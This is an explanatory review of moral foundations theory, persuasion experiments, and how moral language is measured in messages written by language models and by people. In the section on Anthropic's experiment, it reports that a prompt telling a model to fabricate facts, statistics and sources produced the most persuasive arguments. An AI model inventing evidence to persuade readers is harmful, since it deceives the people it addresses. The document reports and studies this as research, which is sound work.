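# Moral appeals in persuasive messages, and how language models compare with human persuaders

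## Moral foundations theory and how persuasion is measured

Moral foundations theory, from social psychology, holds that people judge right and wrong by several concerns, called moral foundations. The standard list has five: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. A moral appeal supports a position by invoking one of them. Persuasion researchers took up the theory because it offers a simple prediction, that an appeal works best on readers who already hold the concern it invokes. They now also apply it to language models, AI systems trained on text that write messages and hold conversations. The results so far are inconsistent. Researchers who count words have found more moral language in messages from models than in messages from people, but those who run randomised experiments attribute the models' success mainly to the volume of factual claims.

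Take a carbon tax, a charge on each tonne of carbon dioxide that a company emits. A supporter could defend it through any of the five foundations:

- Care: Dirty air hurts small children most, and this tax will protect them.
- Fairness: Whoever makes the mess should pay to clean it up.
- Loyalty: Our country has always pulled together, and this is our share of the work.
- Authority: The national academy of sciences has given its advice, and responsible citizens respect it.
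- Sanctity: The earth is not a dump, and we should stop defiling it.

The supporter could also leave morality out and say that a tax of 50 dollars a tonne adds roughly 12 cents to the price of a litre of petrol. A reader can check this claim, and it invokes no moral foundation. The care sentence, "dirty air hurts small children most", is both a factual claim and a reason to feel protective. A message can therefore be full of both moral appeals and facts, and counting either one does little to show which of them persuaded the reader.

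### The theory and its five foundations

For decades psychologists mostly followed Lawrence Kohlberg, who treated morality as one thing, justice, which children come to understand in stages. Carol Gilligan argued in 1982 that care was a separate part of morality. Richard Shweder, working in the Indian city of Bhubaneswar, found people who also treated duty to the group and the purity of the body as moral matters. In *Intuitive ethics*, Haidt and Joseph (2004) looked for a common core. They took five works on human universals, cultural differences and the behaviour of other primates, listed the social situations that each described as provoking approval or disapproval, and counted how many works included each situation. Suffering, reciprocity and hierarchy appeared in all five. Haidt and Joseph added purity on separate grounds, tracing it to disgust and the avoidance of disease. Loyalty to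 one's group, now an established part of the theory, appeared only in an endnote, as the best candidate for a fifth foundation. A tally of five works is weak evidence for a claim about human nature, so the theory depends on the evidence that came later.

Graham, Haidt and colleagues (2013) set out the theory in full in *Moral Foundations Theory*. They rest it on four claims and say that psychologists would have to abandon it if any one of them failed. The first is that part of morality is innate, meaning "organized in advance of experience". They illustrate this with young rhesus monkeys that had no fear of snakes. After a single video of an adult monkey recoiling from a toy snake, the young monkeys feared the snake too, but a video of a monkey recoiling from flowers did not make them fear flowers. The second claim is that culture then modifies what is innate. A girl who grows up bowing to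 elders in a traditional Hindu household acquires a quick sense of rank and deference that a girl from a secular American home may never develop, though both started with the same capacity. The third is that moral judgement is intuitive. A feeling of approval or disapproval comes first, and reasoning mostly follows, to justify the feeling to other people. The fourth is that there are many foundations, because our ancestors faced many recurring social problems.

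| Foundation | Opposite | Ancestral problem | Present-day triggers | Typical emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Harm | Protecting children | Baby seals, cute cartoon characters | Compassion for the victim, anger at the perpetrator |
| Fairness | Cheating | Gaining from two-way partnerships | Marital fidelity, broken vending machines | Anger, gratitude, guilt |
| Loyalty | Betrayal | Forming cohesive coalitions | Sports teams, nations | Group pride, rage at traitors |
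| Authority | Subversion | Getting on within hierarchies | Bosses, respected professionals | Respect, fear |
| Sanctity (or purity) | Degradation | Avoiding infectious disease | Immigration, unconventional sexuality | Disgust |

The claim about intuition matters most for persuasion. If people judge by intuition first and find reasons afterward, giving reasons should do little to persuade a reader whose intuition disagrees. Graham and colleagues draw this conclusion in *Moral Foundations Theory* about abortion, gay marriage and welfare spending, saying that nobody should expect arguments on these issues to convince the other side. Haidt and Joseph had been more hopeful in 2004, when they suggested that supporters of gay marriage talk to conservatives about order and stability. This was an early case of moral reframing, which means arguing from the moral foundations that the audience holds.

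The theory's proponents meant the list of foundations to be open to revision. In 2007 they offered a thousand dollars to anyone who could establish a new foundation or show that an existing one should be removed. Nobody won the full prize, but three entries, proposing liberty, efficiency (as against waste) and ownership, earned 500 dollars each. Haidt proposed liberty, with oppression as its opposite, as a sixth foundation in 2012. Zangari, Greco and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models*, describe it as resentment of domination and a drive for autonomy, which often clashes with respect for authority. Liberty appeals are awkward for supporters of a carbon tax, since the easiest one ("no government should tell me how to heat my home") favours the opponents.

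### Liberals and conservatives

The theory's best-known finding concerns American politics. Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2009), in *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Different Sets of Moral Foundations*, predicted that liberals build their morality mainly on care and fairness, which they call the individualizing foundations, while conservatives draw about evenly on all five, including the three "binding" ones of loyalty, authority and sanctity. They tested this in four ways:

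- 1,613 visitors to a research website rated how relevant 15 considerations were to their moral decisions, such as whether someone was denied their rights.
- 2,212 citizens or residents of the United States also rated their agreement with concrete statements, for example that a soldier should obey an order he disagrees with.
- 8,193 volunteers named the sum of money for which they would kick a dog in the head, renounce their citizenship or do other things that violate a foundation.
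- The researchers scored 69 Unitarian and 34 Southern Baptist sermons with a moral dictionary, a word list for measuring moral language.

The results fit the pattern fairly well. Holding age, gender, income and education constant, the researchers estimated that people one standard deviation more conservative in political identity agreed less with the concrete statements about care (by 0.32 standard deviations) and fairness (0.43), and more with those about loyalty (0.67), authority (0.62) and sanctity (0.57). These are differences of degree, since people across the spectrum rated care and fairness as highly relevant, and liberals did not, on average, call the other three irrelevant.

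The money questions gave less clear-cut results. Once the researchers controlled for religious attendance and other traits, conservatives were slightly *more* reluctant than liberals to violate care and fairness for pay. Graham, Haidt and Nosek suspect that conservatives dislike trading off any moral rule. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result.

Participants chose to visit the websites, and liberals outnumbered conservatives by more than three to one among the 1,613 and by more than four to one among the 8,193. Graham, Haidt and Nosek therefore warn against treating their averages as estimates for the whole population. A later representative sample of US citizens showed the same pattern, which makes its direction much less doubtful. The exact sizes of the differences are less certain because some of the scales were poor. Internal consistency, which measures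 how closely the answers to a scale's questions correlate, should conventionally reach 0.70, but it was 0.24 for the loyalty statements.

### Measuring the foundations across cultures

The political pattern also appears abroad. Graham and colleagues report correlations between conservatism and each foundation for 12 areas of the world. They average −0.20 for care, −0.32 for fairness, 0.37 for loyalty, 0.48 for authority and 0.49 for sanctity, and each foundation's correlation has the same sign in every area. The pattern is weakest for care, where the correlation is −0.35 in the United States and −0.04 in Africa, though only 153 Africans took part. All participants answered in English on the internet, so they were probably more Westernised than their neighbours.

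Moral foundations scores may not mean the same thing in different places. The standard instrument was a 30-item Moral Foundations Questionnaire from 2011, and researchers can compare its averages between two countries only if people in both understand and use the questions alike, a condition psychologists call measurement invariance. Doğruyol and colleagues (2019), in *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory*, tested a short form in 30 societies, some Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) and some not, and reported a stable structure of five factors. Iurino and Saucier (2020) tested a 20-item short form in 27 countries and found that it lacked measurement invariance. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Doğruyol and colleagues pooled societies into two large groups, which can hide differences between individual countries. The problem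 also arises within the United States, where one study found the same factors among Black and white college students, but researchers could not compare the two groups' scores directly.

Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023), in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, responded by building a new questionnaire. They wrote 116 candidate items, tested them in the United States, India, Iran, Ecuador and China, and discarded the ones that failed, aiming for a final set of 36, six per foundation. The main change to the theory is that fairness splits into equality and proportionality. Equality covers intuitions about equal treatment and equal outcomes, while proportionality covers intuitions that people should be rewarded in line with their merit or contribution. Someone can care about both, so the two are not ends of one scale.

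PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures* (2024) reports that liberals scored higher on care and equality with the new questionnaire, while conservatives scored higher on proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. The old finding that liberals care more about fairness seems partly due to the old questions, which were mostly about equality. A researcher who labels appeals to proportionality and appeals to equality as fairness therefore merges two kinds of appeal that may suit opposite audiences. For example, "Whoever makes the mess should pay" appeals to proportionality, while a promise to return the revenue as an identical cheque to every citizen appeals to equality.

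The new samples are broader but still limited. The largest round included 3,902 people from 19 populations, only about 200 from each, and Atari acknowledges that everyone had enough education to complete an online survey.

### Two rival accounts

Some psychologists reject the idea of separate moral foundations. Kurt Gray, Liane Young and Adam Waytz argued in 2012 that every moral judgement fits one template, an agent who intends harm and a victim who suffers it. The harm need only be perceived, so an act with no obvious victim still fits if the person condemning it sees one. The writer Sam Harris similarly argued that believers object to the desecration of a Qur'an because they expect harm to follow, in this world or the next. On this account, if the sanctity sentence about the carbon tax works, it does so because readers picture a damaged earth and the people who will suffer as a result.

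Graham and colleagues reply that "harm" then covers anything a person thinks is bad, and so explains nothing. They also cite experimental results that a single process should not produce. Young and Saxe found that intent matters much more when people judge an assault than when they judge incest. Other experimenters found that a bad smell or a dirty room makes moral judgements harsher, even though the acts being judged cause no more suffering.

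The evidence from smells and dirty rooms now looks weak. Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin pooled the experiments on incidental disgust in 2015 and found a small effect that disappeared when they corrected for publication bias. The evidence about intention is stronger, but Gray objects to comparisons of this type because researchers' examples of impurity tend to be bizarre as well as impure, and strangeness alone could change how people judge them. It is hard to say which side is right about the underlying mental processes, but researchers can vary the wording of a message and measure its effect without settling that question.

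Oliver Scott Curry, an anthropologist, agrees that morality has several parts but derives them differently. In the theory of morality as cooperation, each moral rule is a solution to a problem of living together, and Curry counts seven: helping kin, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting property. In a 2019 study with Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse, Curry searched ethnographic records from 60 societies and found that nearly all the recorded moral judgements of these behaviours were positive. Curry objects that no principle generates the list in moral foundations theory, and that this is why it leaves out family, bravery and property but includes sanctity, which is not obviously a kind of cooperation.

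Graham and colleagues wrote before that study, but their general answer to rival lists applies. They compare the foundations to planets. Astronomers named the most visible objects orbiting the sun first, and nobody supposed the list was complete. Ownership was already one of their prize-winning candidates for a new foundation. They also set five tests for new foundations, including that people react automatically to violations, that the concern is widespread across cultures and that it has a ready evolutionary explanation. This answers the charge that the list is incomplete. It concedes much of the other charge, because the tests can screen candidates but do not predict which ones should exist. Persuasion researchers mostly use the five foundations anyway, as labels that already have questionnaires and word lists.

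### How a persuasion experiment works

A questionnaire can show that a person values loyalty, but not that a sentence about loyalty will change that person's mind about a carbon tax. Asking people which argument seems strongest does not show this either, because people may admire an argument without changing their opinion. In *The Moral Debater*, for example, Alshomary, El Baff and colleagues (2022) had three liberals and three conservatives rank computer-generated arguments by how effectively they challenged or supported the reader's own view. Such rankings record only how good the arguments seemed.

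Researchers usually measure a change of opinion by asking participants to rate their support for a policy from 0 to 100. They then randomly assign each participant to read the persuasive message or to join a control group, which reads nothing or something unrelated. Afterwards everyone rates the policy again. The persuasive effect is the difference that emerges between the two groups' ratings. Because the groups were assigned at random, they should be alike on average in age, politics, stubbornness and everything else, so this difference comes from either the message or chance.

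In an invented example, a thousand people rate a carbon tax from 0 to 100, and the average is 40. Half of them read a message in its favour, and their average rises to 49. The control group's average rises to 42, perhaps because the questions alone made people think about the climate. The persuasive effect is 49 − 42 = 7 percentage points. Without a control group, the researcher would have reported 9. The message may have moved every reader by 7 points, or a tenth of them by 70, so the effect does not mean that 7% of readers changed sides.

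The researcher still has to rule out chance. Suppose the ratings within each group of 500 have a standard deviation of 25. The standard error of the gap is √(25²/500 + 25²/500), or about 1.6, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 3.9 to 10.1. If people's first ratings correlate at 0.8 with their later ones, the researcher can subtract the part of each later rating that the first one predicts, which cuts the remaining standard deviation to 15 and narrows the interval to about 5.1 to 8.9. Comparing two persuaders takes even more people. If a second message, tested on another 500 people, has an effect of 9 points, its lead of 2 points has a margin of error of about 1.9, so the researcher can barely tell the two messages apart.

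The same logic applies to parts of a message. To learn whether a moral appeal matters, a researcher has to randomise the appeal and keep everything else the same. This is difficult because adding the care sentence to a message also adds a claim about air pollution and children.

Even a clean effect doesn't show how the message worked. The usual framework for studying this is the elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1980s. "Elaboration" means thinking a message through. People with the motivation and ability to do so take the central route, where the quality of the arguments decides the outcome and any change of attitude tends to last. Others take the peripheral route and go by cues such as the speaker's expertise or the length of the argument. In a 1984 experiment, Petty and Cacioppo gave students either three or nine arguments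 for a new final exam. Some students read strong arguments and others read weak ones. Students who thought the exam was ten years off agreed more after reading nine arguments than three, whether the arguments were strong or weak. Students who thought they would have to take it themselves agreed more after nine strong arguments than three, but less after nine weak ones than three. A message packed with factual claims could therefore persuade an attentive reader because the claims are good reasons, and an inattentive reader because there are so many of them. Moral appeals could also work by either route, since a reader might weigh "whoever makes the mess should pay" as a premise or accept it because it sounds right.

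## Counting moral language in text

In 2009, Graham, Haidt and Nosek used the original Moral Foundations Dictionary to compare Unitarian and Baptist sermons. Its developers had picked the words by hand, from thesauruses and conversations with colleagues. According to *Morality-Based Assertion and Homophily on Social Media*, the dictionary has 156 whole words, such as "kill", and 168 stems, which match any word that begins with them. Every entry stands for the virtue or the vice side of a foundation, or for morality in general. "Kill" belongs to the vice side of care, so it raises a text's care score if the researcher adds the two sides together.

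### From a word list to a score

To score a text, a program splits it into words, looks up each one and adds 1 to a foundation's total whenever it finds a match. The researcher can then divide by the length of the text:

score for a foundation = 100 × matches for that foundation ÷ all words in the text

This invented sentence has 20 words: "A carbon tax will protect our children from harm, and it will make every big company obey the same law." If the dictionary lists "protect" and "harm" under care, and "obey" and "law" under authority, then care and authority each score 100 × 2 ÷ 20 = 10, and the other three foundations score 0. The zero for fairness looks wrong, since the second half of the sentence is about holding every big company to the same law.

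Frederic Hopp and colleagues tried to fix this problem, among others, with the extended Moral Foundations Dictionary of 2021. Instead of asking experts to assign words to foundations, they gave hundreds of ordinary Americans news articles to read. For each article they assigned the reader one foundation at random and asked for every passage that reflected it to be highlighted. A word's weight is the share of sightings that ended in a highlight:

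weight of a word for a foundation = times readers highlighted it for that foundation ÷ times readers looking for that foundation saw it

If readers looking for care saw "kill" 500 times and highlighted it 400 times, its care weight would be 0.8. Each of the dictionary's 3,270 words has five weights, one per foundation, and a text's score is the average over the words that match:

score for a foundation = sum of the matched words' weights for it ÷ number of matched words

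With invented weights, the carbon tax sentence now comes out like this:

| Matched word | Care | Fairness | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| protect | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| harm | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| obey | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| law | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Average | 0.225 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

The fairness score is no longer zero, because people looking for fairness sometimes highlighted passages about law. But this formula divides by the number of *matched* words, so adding 200 words about petrol prices, none of them in the dictionary, would not change any of the scores. The scores describe the mix of moral language in a text but not the amount. To measure the amount, a researcher needs the density of moral words, which is 4 ÷ 20, or 20%, in the example sentence. Two studies that both report a "moral score" may therefore be measuring different things.

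### Where word counts go wrong

An opponent of the tax could write, "A carbon tax will never protect our children from harm, and it will not make any company obey the law." This sentence also has 20 words and the same four matches, so every score is identical. Identical scores are tolerable if the researcher only wants to know which concerns a text touches on, since the opponent is also talking about children's safety. They are a serious problem if the researcher wants to know which side used which appeal, or whether a writer raised a concern only to dismiss it.

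Words that belong to the topic cause more trouble. "The health committee will publish the draft law on Tuesday" contains no moral appeal. But if the dictionary lists "health" under care and "law" under authority, two of the sentence's ten words match, giving it the same 20% density as the plea to protect children. Messages about hospitals or courts will score as moral even when they make no moral appeal, so researchers should compare messages on the same topic.

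Word lists can also miss or misclassify moral appeals that don't use explicit moral vocabulary. "Whoever makes the mess should pay to clean it up" is an argument from fairness, but none of its words is obviously about fairness, and a dictionary that lists "clean" under sanctity would count it as a sanctity appeal. More generally, Zangari and colleagues say that word lists often miss moral judgements that depend on context.

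The number of moral words a dictionary finds also depends on the length of the text. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer*, counted dictionary matches in Reddit posts and found that the count correlated with post length at 0.59 for the original dictionary, 0.72 for a larger second version and 0.98 for the extended one. A raw count from the extended dictionary therefore measures little besides length. Dividing by length removed the correlation, but a single word could still determine a post's label. One 140-word post counted as an authority text because it contained "refuse" once. Scores are also less stable in very short texts, since one match adds 10 percentage points in a ten-word message and half a point in a 200-word one.

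The dictionaries also differ in which words they include. Only 281 words appear in both the original and the second version, less than half of the original list, and 89.5% of the words in the extended dictionary appear in neither. When Hopp and colleagues scored nearly 2,000 news articles with the second and extended versions, the scores for the same side of the same foundation correlated at only 0.16 to 0.62. Some entries reflect their compilers' assumptions. The second version lists "father" under authority and "mother" under care, so mentioning somebody's mother raises a post's care score even if the post describes no caring. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that many published findings based on these lists should be re-examined, which seems right.

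### Trained classifiers

The main alternative to a word list is a classifier, a model that learns from labelled examples. Human annotators read thousands of texts and label the moral foundations in each. The developer then trains a small language model to predict those labels and tests it on texts held back from training. Because the classifier processes the whole passage, it can in principle distinguish a neutral use of "law", as in "the draft law", from a moral one, as in a tweet urging parents to "teach your kids to OBEY THE LAW".

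Nguyen and colleagues trained Mformer, a set of five classifiers, one for each moral foundation, on 87,135 tweets, news sentences and Reddit comments. It outperformed the existing methods on texts of the same kinds that were not used in training.

Researchers report a classifier's accuracy mainly in two ways. The first is AUC, the chance that the classifier gives a higher score to a random text that contains the moral foundation than to a random text that doesn't, so random guessing scores 0.5. The second is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which requires a cut-off score above which a text is counted as containing the foundation. Suppose 20 of 100 messages contain a care appeal, and a classifier flags 30 messages, 15 of them correctly. Its precision is 15 ÷ 30 = 0.50, its recall is 15 ÷ 20 = 0.75, and its F1 is 0.60.

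Classifiers lose accuracy on kinds of text they were not trained on. In *Less Is Moral*, Fu and Rizoiu (2026) measured this loss for several systems, including their own classifier, CHARM. Mformer and CHARM were trained on tweets but not on the other three kinds of text in the table. MoVa and Qwen are general language models that classify on instruction, without special training. The figures are F1 scores.

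| System | Tweets | Debate arguments | Everyday social norms | Short stories of wrongdoing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mformer | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| CHARM | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.67 |
| MoVa | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.79 |

Debate arguments are the closest of these to persuasive messages, and no system achieves an F1 above 0.54 on them. Mformer's AUC, however, falls only from 0.89 on tweets to 0.86 on debate arguments, so it still ranks arguments from less to more moral almost as well as it ranks tweets. F1 also depends on the cut-off and on how common each foundation is, which probably explains much of its drop. If so, a researcher could use Mformer to check whether one set of arguments scores higher than another on care, but shouldn't rely on it to estimate what percentage of them contain a care appeal. The debate set has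 only 320 arguments, so even this conclusion is tentative.

A classifier trained on text from one social media site can perform worse on text from another. Skórski and Landowska (2025), in *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models*, tested one classifier on tweets after training it on either other tweets or Reddit comments. Its F1 was lower for every moral foundation when it was trained on Reddit comments, at 0.70 instead of 0.79 for care and 0.54 instead of 0.70 for loyalty.

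### Language models as annotators

A researcher can also skip the training, describe the five foundations to a general language model and ask which of them a text expresses. The wording of the request matters a good deal. *MoVa* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared asking GPT-4o-mini about one foundation at a time with asking about all five at once. On Reddit comments, asking about all five at once raised F1 from 0.21 to 0.43 for authority and from 0.14 to 0.38 for sanctity. The foundations tend to occur together, and the model seems to use its answer on one to inform the next. Most of the improvement returned when the model was again asked about one foundation at a time but was given its labels for the other four.

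Whether prompted language models are good annotators depends on what counts as the right answer. *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models*, from July 2025, found that they did badly, missing between 54% and 90% of the texts that contained loyalty or sanctity. A month later, the same two researchers reported nearly the opposite in *Beyond Human Judgment* (Skorski and Landowska, 2025), where language models typically ranked in the top quarter of annotators. On average, the models missed 19.4% of moral content, compared with 52.7% for human annotators, but raised somewhat more false alarms (16.1% against 10.1%).

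Both studies tested Claude Sonnet 4, and both included the same collection of Reddit comments. The model missed 69.5% of the sanctity cases in July and 7.9% in August. The main change was the rule for deciding which comments contained sanctity. In July, one annotator's mark was enough, even if nobody else who read the comment marked it. In August, Skorski and Landowska estimated how reliable each annotator was and inferred the most probable label from all the marks, so a single annotator's mark counted for less.

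The second rule is more sensible, but it may overstate the models' accuracy. Skorski and Landowska counted the model as an annotator when they estimated the true labels, so its answers influenced the labels they graded it against. They also asked an expert to review posts in which the model had marked much more moral content than people had, and the expert mostly agreed with the model. In one of these posts, somebody scolds a cat owner for waiting a week to report a stolen cat to the police. No human annotator had marked the post as moral, whereas Claude marked care, fairness and authority, the last because the writer appeals to the police. The authority label is defensible, though it seems unlikely that the writer was invoking respect for hierarchy.

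Human annotators disagree a lot about these labels. Skorski and Landowska measured agreement on a scale where 0 means that two annotators give the same yes-or-no answer half the time and 1 means that they always do. Agreement on the highlighted news articles used to build the extended dictionary ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, depending on the foundation. At 0.33, two annotators agree only about two times in three. Trained annotators reached 0.52 to 0.71 on tweets and 0.64 to 0.83 on Reddit comments. Some of the disagreement is systematic. *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) describes classifiers that learn the habits of individual annotators and that predicted people's labels of tweets better than a standard classifier that ignores who the annotator is.

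The language models in these tests date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well do better. But no model can agree with annotators who contradict each other, so some error will remain. Chen and colleagues advise researchers to rely on averages over many texts and to check the label on any single text before using it.

### A bargaining agent and the word "protect"

Averages don't help when the labels are systematically wrong. *Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE* (Arnold, 2026) provides an example. It describes an AI agent that played economic games against people and other AI systems in a competition. In the persuasion game, a seller offers a product at a fixed price in each round, and only the seller knows whether it is good. Arnold's agent first decided whether to recommend buying or passing, and a language model then wrote the message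 to the buyer.

Arnold used a moral dictionary to sort 9,337 of these messages by foundation. Each message with at least two dictionary matches in total got the label of the foundation with the most matches. Buyers bought after 65.8% of the loyalty messages and 30.9% of the care messages. Differences this large between foundations would be extremely unlikely by chance (p ≈ 10⁻¹³²), but they don't by themselves show that appeals to care put buyers off.

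Arnold examined the care messages and found that about half (50.1%) were honest advice *not* to buy, compared with 6% to 17% for the other foundations. A typical one included the phrases "pass on this unit" and "protecting your capital". When a buyer followed this advice, the analysis recorded a failure. The most common matches for care were "protect" (1,036 times), "safe" (971), "secure" (519) and "risk" (402), which in a sales game mostly express financial caution. When Arnold deleted these warning words from the dictionary, only 14 of the 2,125 care messages were still labelled as care.

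Leaving out the advice to pass narrows the gap between loyalty and care from 34.8 points to 18.6. The same few words still determine how the pitches are labelled, so the remaining gap may exist because buyers hesitate when a seller brings up risk, rather than because care appeals are less effective. The agent also chose its moral framing partly by what had worked in earlier games, so the framings were not randomly assigned across opponents and situations. Arnold therefore calls the results correlational and says that establishing cause would require a randomised experiment.

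### What a count can support

A moral word count shows which words appear in a text and how often, and anyone using the same dictionary and program will get the same number. If the messages are about the same topic and the researcher corrects for length, the counts can establish that one group of messages uses more care vocabulary than another. Carlos Carrasco-Farré's counts of moral words in arguments by language models and by people support this kind of conclusion.

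Counting words can't show what a writer meant to do. Arnold's agent wrote "protect" to talk buyers out of a bad purchase, and a campaigner might write it to stir compassion, but each use adds one to the care total. Classifiers and language models make fewer such mistakes because they consider context, but they also only describe the text. Only an experiment can show whether the word changes a reader's mind.

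## Moral language in messages written by models and by people

Later papers usually cite Carrasco-Farré's *Large Language Models are as persuasive as humans, but how?* (2024) for the claim that language models use more moral language than people. Its texts come from an experiment that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported in *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* in April 2024. The models are several generations old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest, but the difficulties in interpreting them recur in newer work.

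### Anthropic's experiment with 56 claims

Anthropic's researchers picked 28 topics on which few people have firm views, such as content moderation and ethical rules for space exploration, and wrote a claim on each side of every topic. For each of the 56 claims, three people wrote an argument of about 250 words. They were not experts in persuasion, though the most persuasive author stood to earn a bonus. Claude 3 Opus, then the company's most capable model, wrote four arguments of about the same length for each claim, with a different prompt each time:

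- Compelling case: convince someone who is undecided, sceptical or opposed.
- Role-playing expert: write as an expert persuader, mixing emotion, logic and credibility.
- Logical reasoning: justify the claim with convincing logic.
- Deceptive: make up facts, statistics and sources if that helps.

Readers rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read one argument in its favour and rated their support again. Three people read each argument, and its score was their average rise in support. The human arguments scored highest, but their lead over Claude Opus was not statistically significant. Older and smaller Claude models scored lower.

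This design is better for comparing the two kinds of writer than for measuring the effect of either. No group rated the same claims twice without reading an argument. The control group read arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and hardly changed its ratings, so random answering is unlikely to explain the changes in the other groups. But people who are sure about the freezing point of water may still drift on space ethics, or raise their rating because they think the researchers expect it. Either effect should apply equally to both kinds of argument, so it matters less for the comparison. Most readers changed their rating by one point or not at all, so the experiment could easily have missed a small difference between Opus and people.

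### Moral words in the two sets of arguments

Carrasco-Farré scored the arguments with the extended Moral Foundations Dictionary and found that those by Opus averaged 12.09 moral words and those by people 9.91. Opus used more moral words under all four prompts, including the one that asked for logical reasoning. Its arguments were also harder to read, by about one US school grade (13.26 against 12.16). Sentiment was nearly equal (1.00 for Opus and 0.98 for people), but that score subtracts negative words from positive ones, so an argument with many of both can score the same as one with few of either.

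The published confidence intervals are probably too narrow, because each argument seems to have entered the analysis three times. Carrasco-Farré compared 672 entries for Opus with 522 for people, but 56 claims and four prompts make only 224 Opus arguments, a third of 672. Three people rated each argument, so the data probably have one row per rating. The human total is also a multiple of three (3 × 174), although three writers per claim should have produced 168 arguments, and the six extra ones are unexplained. Carrasco-Farré also gives counts for 21 individual words, such as "protect" (162 for Opus, 51 for people) and "dignity" (60 and 9), and all 42 counts are multiples of three.

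Tripling the rows does not change the averages, but it makes the sample look three times as large as it is. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so the correct ones should be about √3, or 1.73, times larger than those published. The overall gap is 2.18 words, with a published interval of 1.44 to 2.92, or 0.74 on either side. Multiplying that margin by 1.73 gives 1.28, which widens the interval to roughly 0.9 to 3.5. The last column of the table shows the same recalculation for each category, based on the published figures. Carrasco-Farré does not report these recalculated values.

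| Category | Opus | People | Gap | Published 95% interval | Recalculated interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All moral words | 12.09 | 9.91 | 2.18 | 1.44 to 2.92 | 0.90 to 3.46 |
| Care | 3.44 | 2.99 | 0.45 | 0.12 to 0.78 | −0.12 to 1.02 |
| Harm | 1.63 | 1.27 | 0.35 | 0.14 to 0.57 | −0.02 to 0.73 |
| Fairness | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 0.10 to 0.39 | −0.01 to 0.50 |
| Cheating | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.14 to 0.40 | 0.04 to 0.50 |
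| Loyalty | 1.81 | 1.73 | 0.08 | −0.15 to 0.31 | −0.32 to 0.48 |
| Authority | 1.80 | 1.40 | 0.40 | 0.15 to 0.65 | −0.03 to 0.83 |
| Sanctity | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.03 to 0.33 | −0.08 to 0.44 |

The overall gap and the gap for cheating remain, but the intervals for care, harm, authority and sanctity now include zero, and fairness is borderline. The cheating result is also uncertain, because Carrasco-Farré tested ten categories. If none of them really differed, there would still be about a one in six chance of a result that strong in at least one. The data therefore support the claim that Opus used more moral words in total, but provide little evidence about which foundations it favoured.

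The recalculation is rough. Arguments about the same claim share vocabulary, so the best analysis would compare Opus's arguments with people's claim by claim. This might narrow the intervals again. Anthropic released the arguments and ratings, so anyone can run this analysis.

Length is a more serious worry, because the published figures are counts per argument, not per hundred words. Opus's 12.09 is 22% more than people's 9.91. If Opus's arguments averaged 275 words and people's 225, length alone would produce the whole gap. Carrasco-Farré also found more varied vocabulary in Opus's arguments, but the measure used tends to rise with length too.

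Opus and people differ more clearly in their choice of words than in their totals. After division by three, Opus used "protect" 24 times per 100 arguments and people 10 times. For "suffering" the figures are 17 and 2, and for "dignity" 9 and 2. People more often wrote "country" (9 against 4) and "love" (6 against 1), and both used "family" about equally. Among the rarer words, "integrity" and "inequalities" are typical of Opus, while "scams" and "bullying" are typical of people. Opus seems to have named abstract values where people named particular wrongs, though some of these words appear only three or four times in all the human arguments. The count for "protect" is open to the same doubt as it was with Arnold's bargaining agent.

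### Why equal persuasion does not reveal the cause

Carrasco-Farré concludes that the models' persuasive abilities "stem from" complex wording and moral language, but the comparison cannot establish this. Opus's extra moral words could raise readers' support by as much as its harder text lowers it. It could also be that neither feature has any effect, or that moral words put readers off and clearer organisation makes up for it. Opus and people would persuade equally well in all three cases, so the averages cannot show which is true.

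Carrasco-Farré concedes most of this elsewhere in the paper, saying that the aim was not to prove causation and that the effects of complexity and moral language might offset each other. It would help to know whether, among arguments for the same claim, those with more moral words persuaded readers more. Even that would not show that the moral words caused the difference, because writers who use more of them may also differ in other ways, such as giving better examples.

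Anthropic's comparison of prompts is slightly more informative, since the same models argued for the same claims. Logical reasoning and evidence worked better than rhetorical and emotional language, even when the evidence was inaccurate, and the deceptive prompt was the most persuasive overall. These early results suggest that factual claims, true or false, may matter more than moral or emotional wording. But the evidence is weak, because a prompt that allows invented statistics also changes an argument's tone, structure and apparent confidence.

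### Donation appeals

Opus used more moral words than people but was no more persuasive. In two newer experiments, a model used more moral words than people and was also more persuasive. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, tested appeals for six real cancer research charities, written as social media posts of at most 280 characters. Each participant saw six posts, three by GPT-4.5 and three by people, without knowing who had written them. Participants could keep a bonus of ten cents or divide any part of it among the charities.

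The human writers in the first experiment were 16 students with training in the behavioural sciences. In the second, Caffier and colleagues tried to give people a better chance by recruiting 164 members of the American public, having them write their personalised posts for readers like themselves, and offering ten dollars each to the writers of the ten most successful posts. Both experiments used the same GPT-4.5 posts.

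| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 658 | 642 |
| Share of the bonus given to the average model post | 14.2% | 13.3% |
| Share of the bonus given to the average human post | 12.7% | 10.5% |
| Average length, model and human | 36.0 and 38.7 words | 36.0 and 30.0 words |
| Model's lead in moral language (d) | 0.86 | 1.09 |
| Model's lead in positive tone (d) | 1.22 | 1.03 |
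| Model's lead in reading grade (d) | 1.21 | 1.07 |

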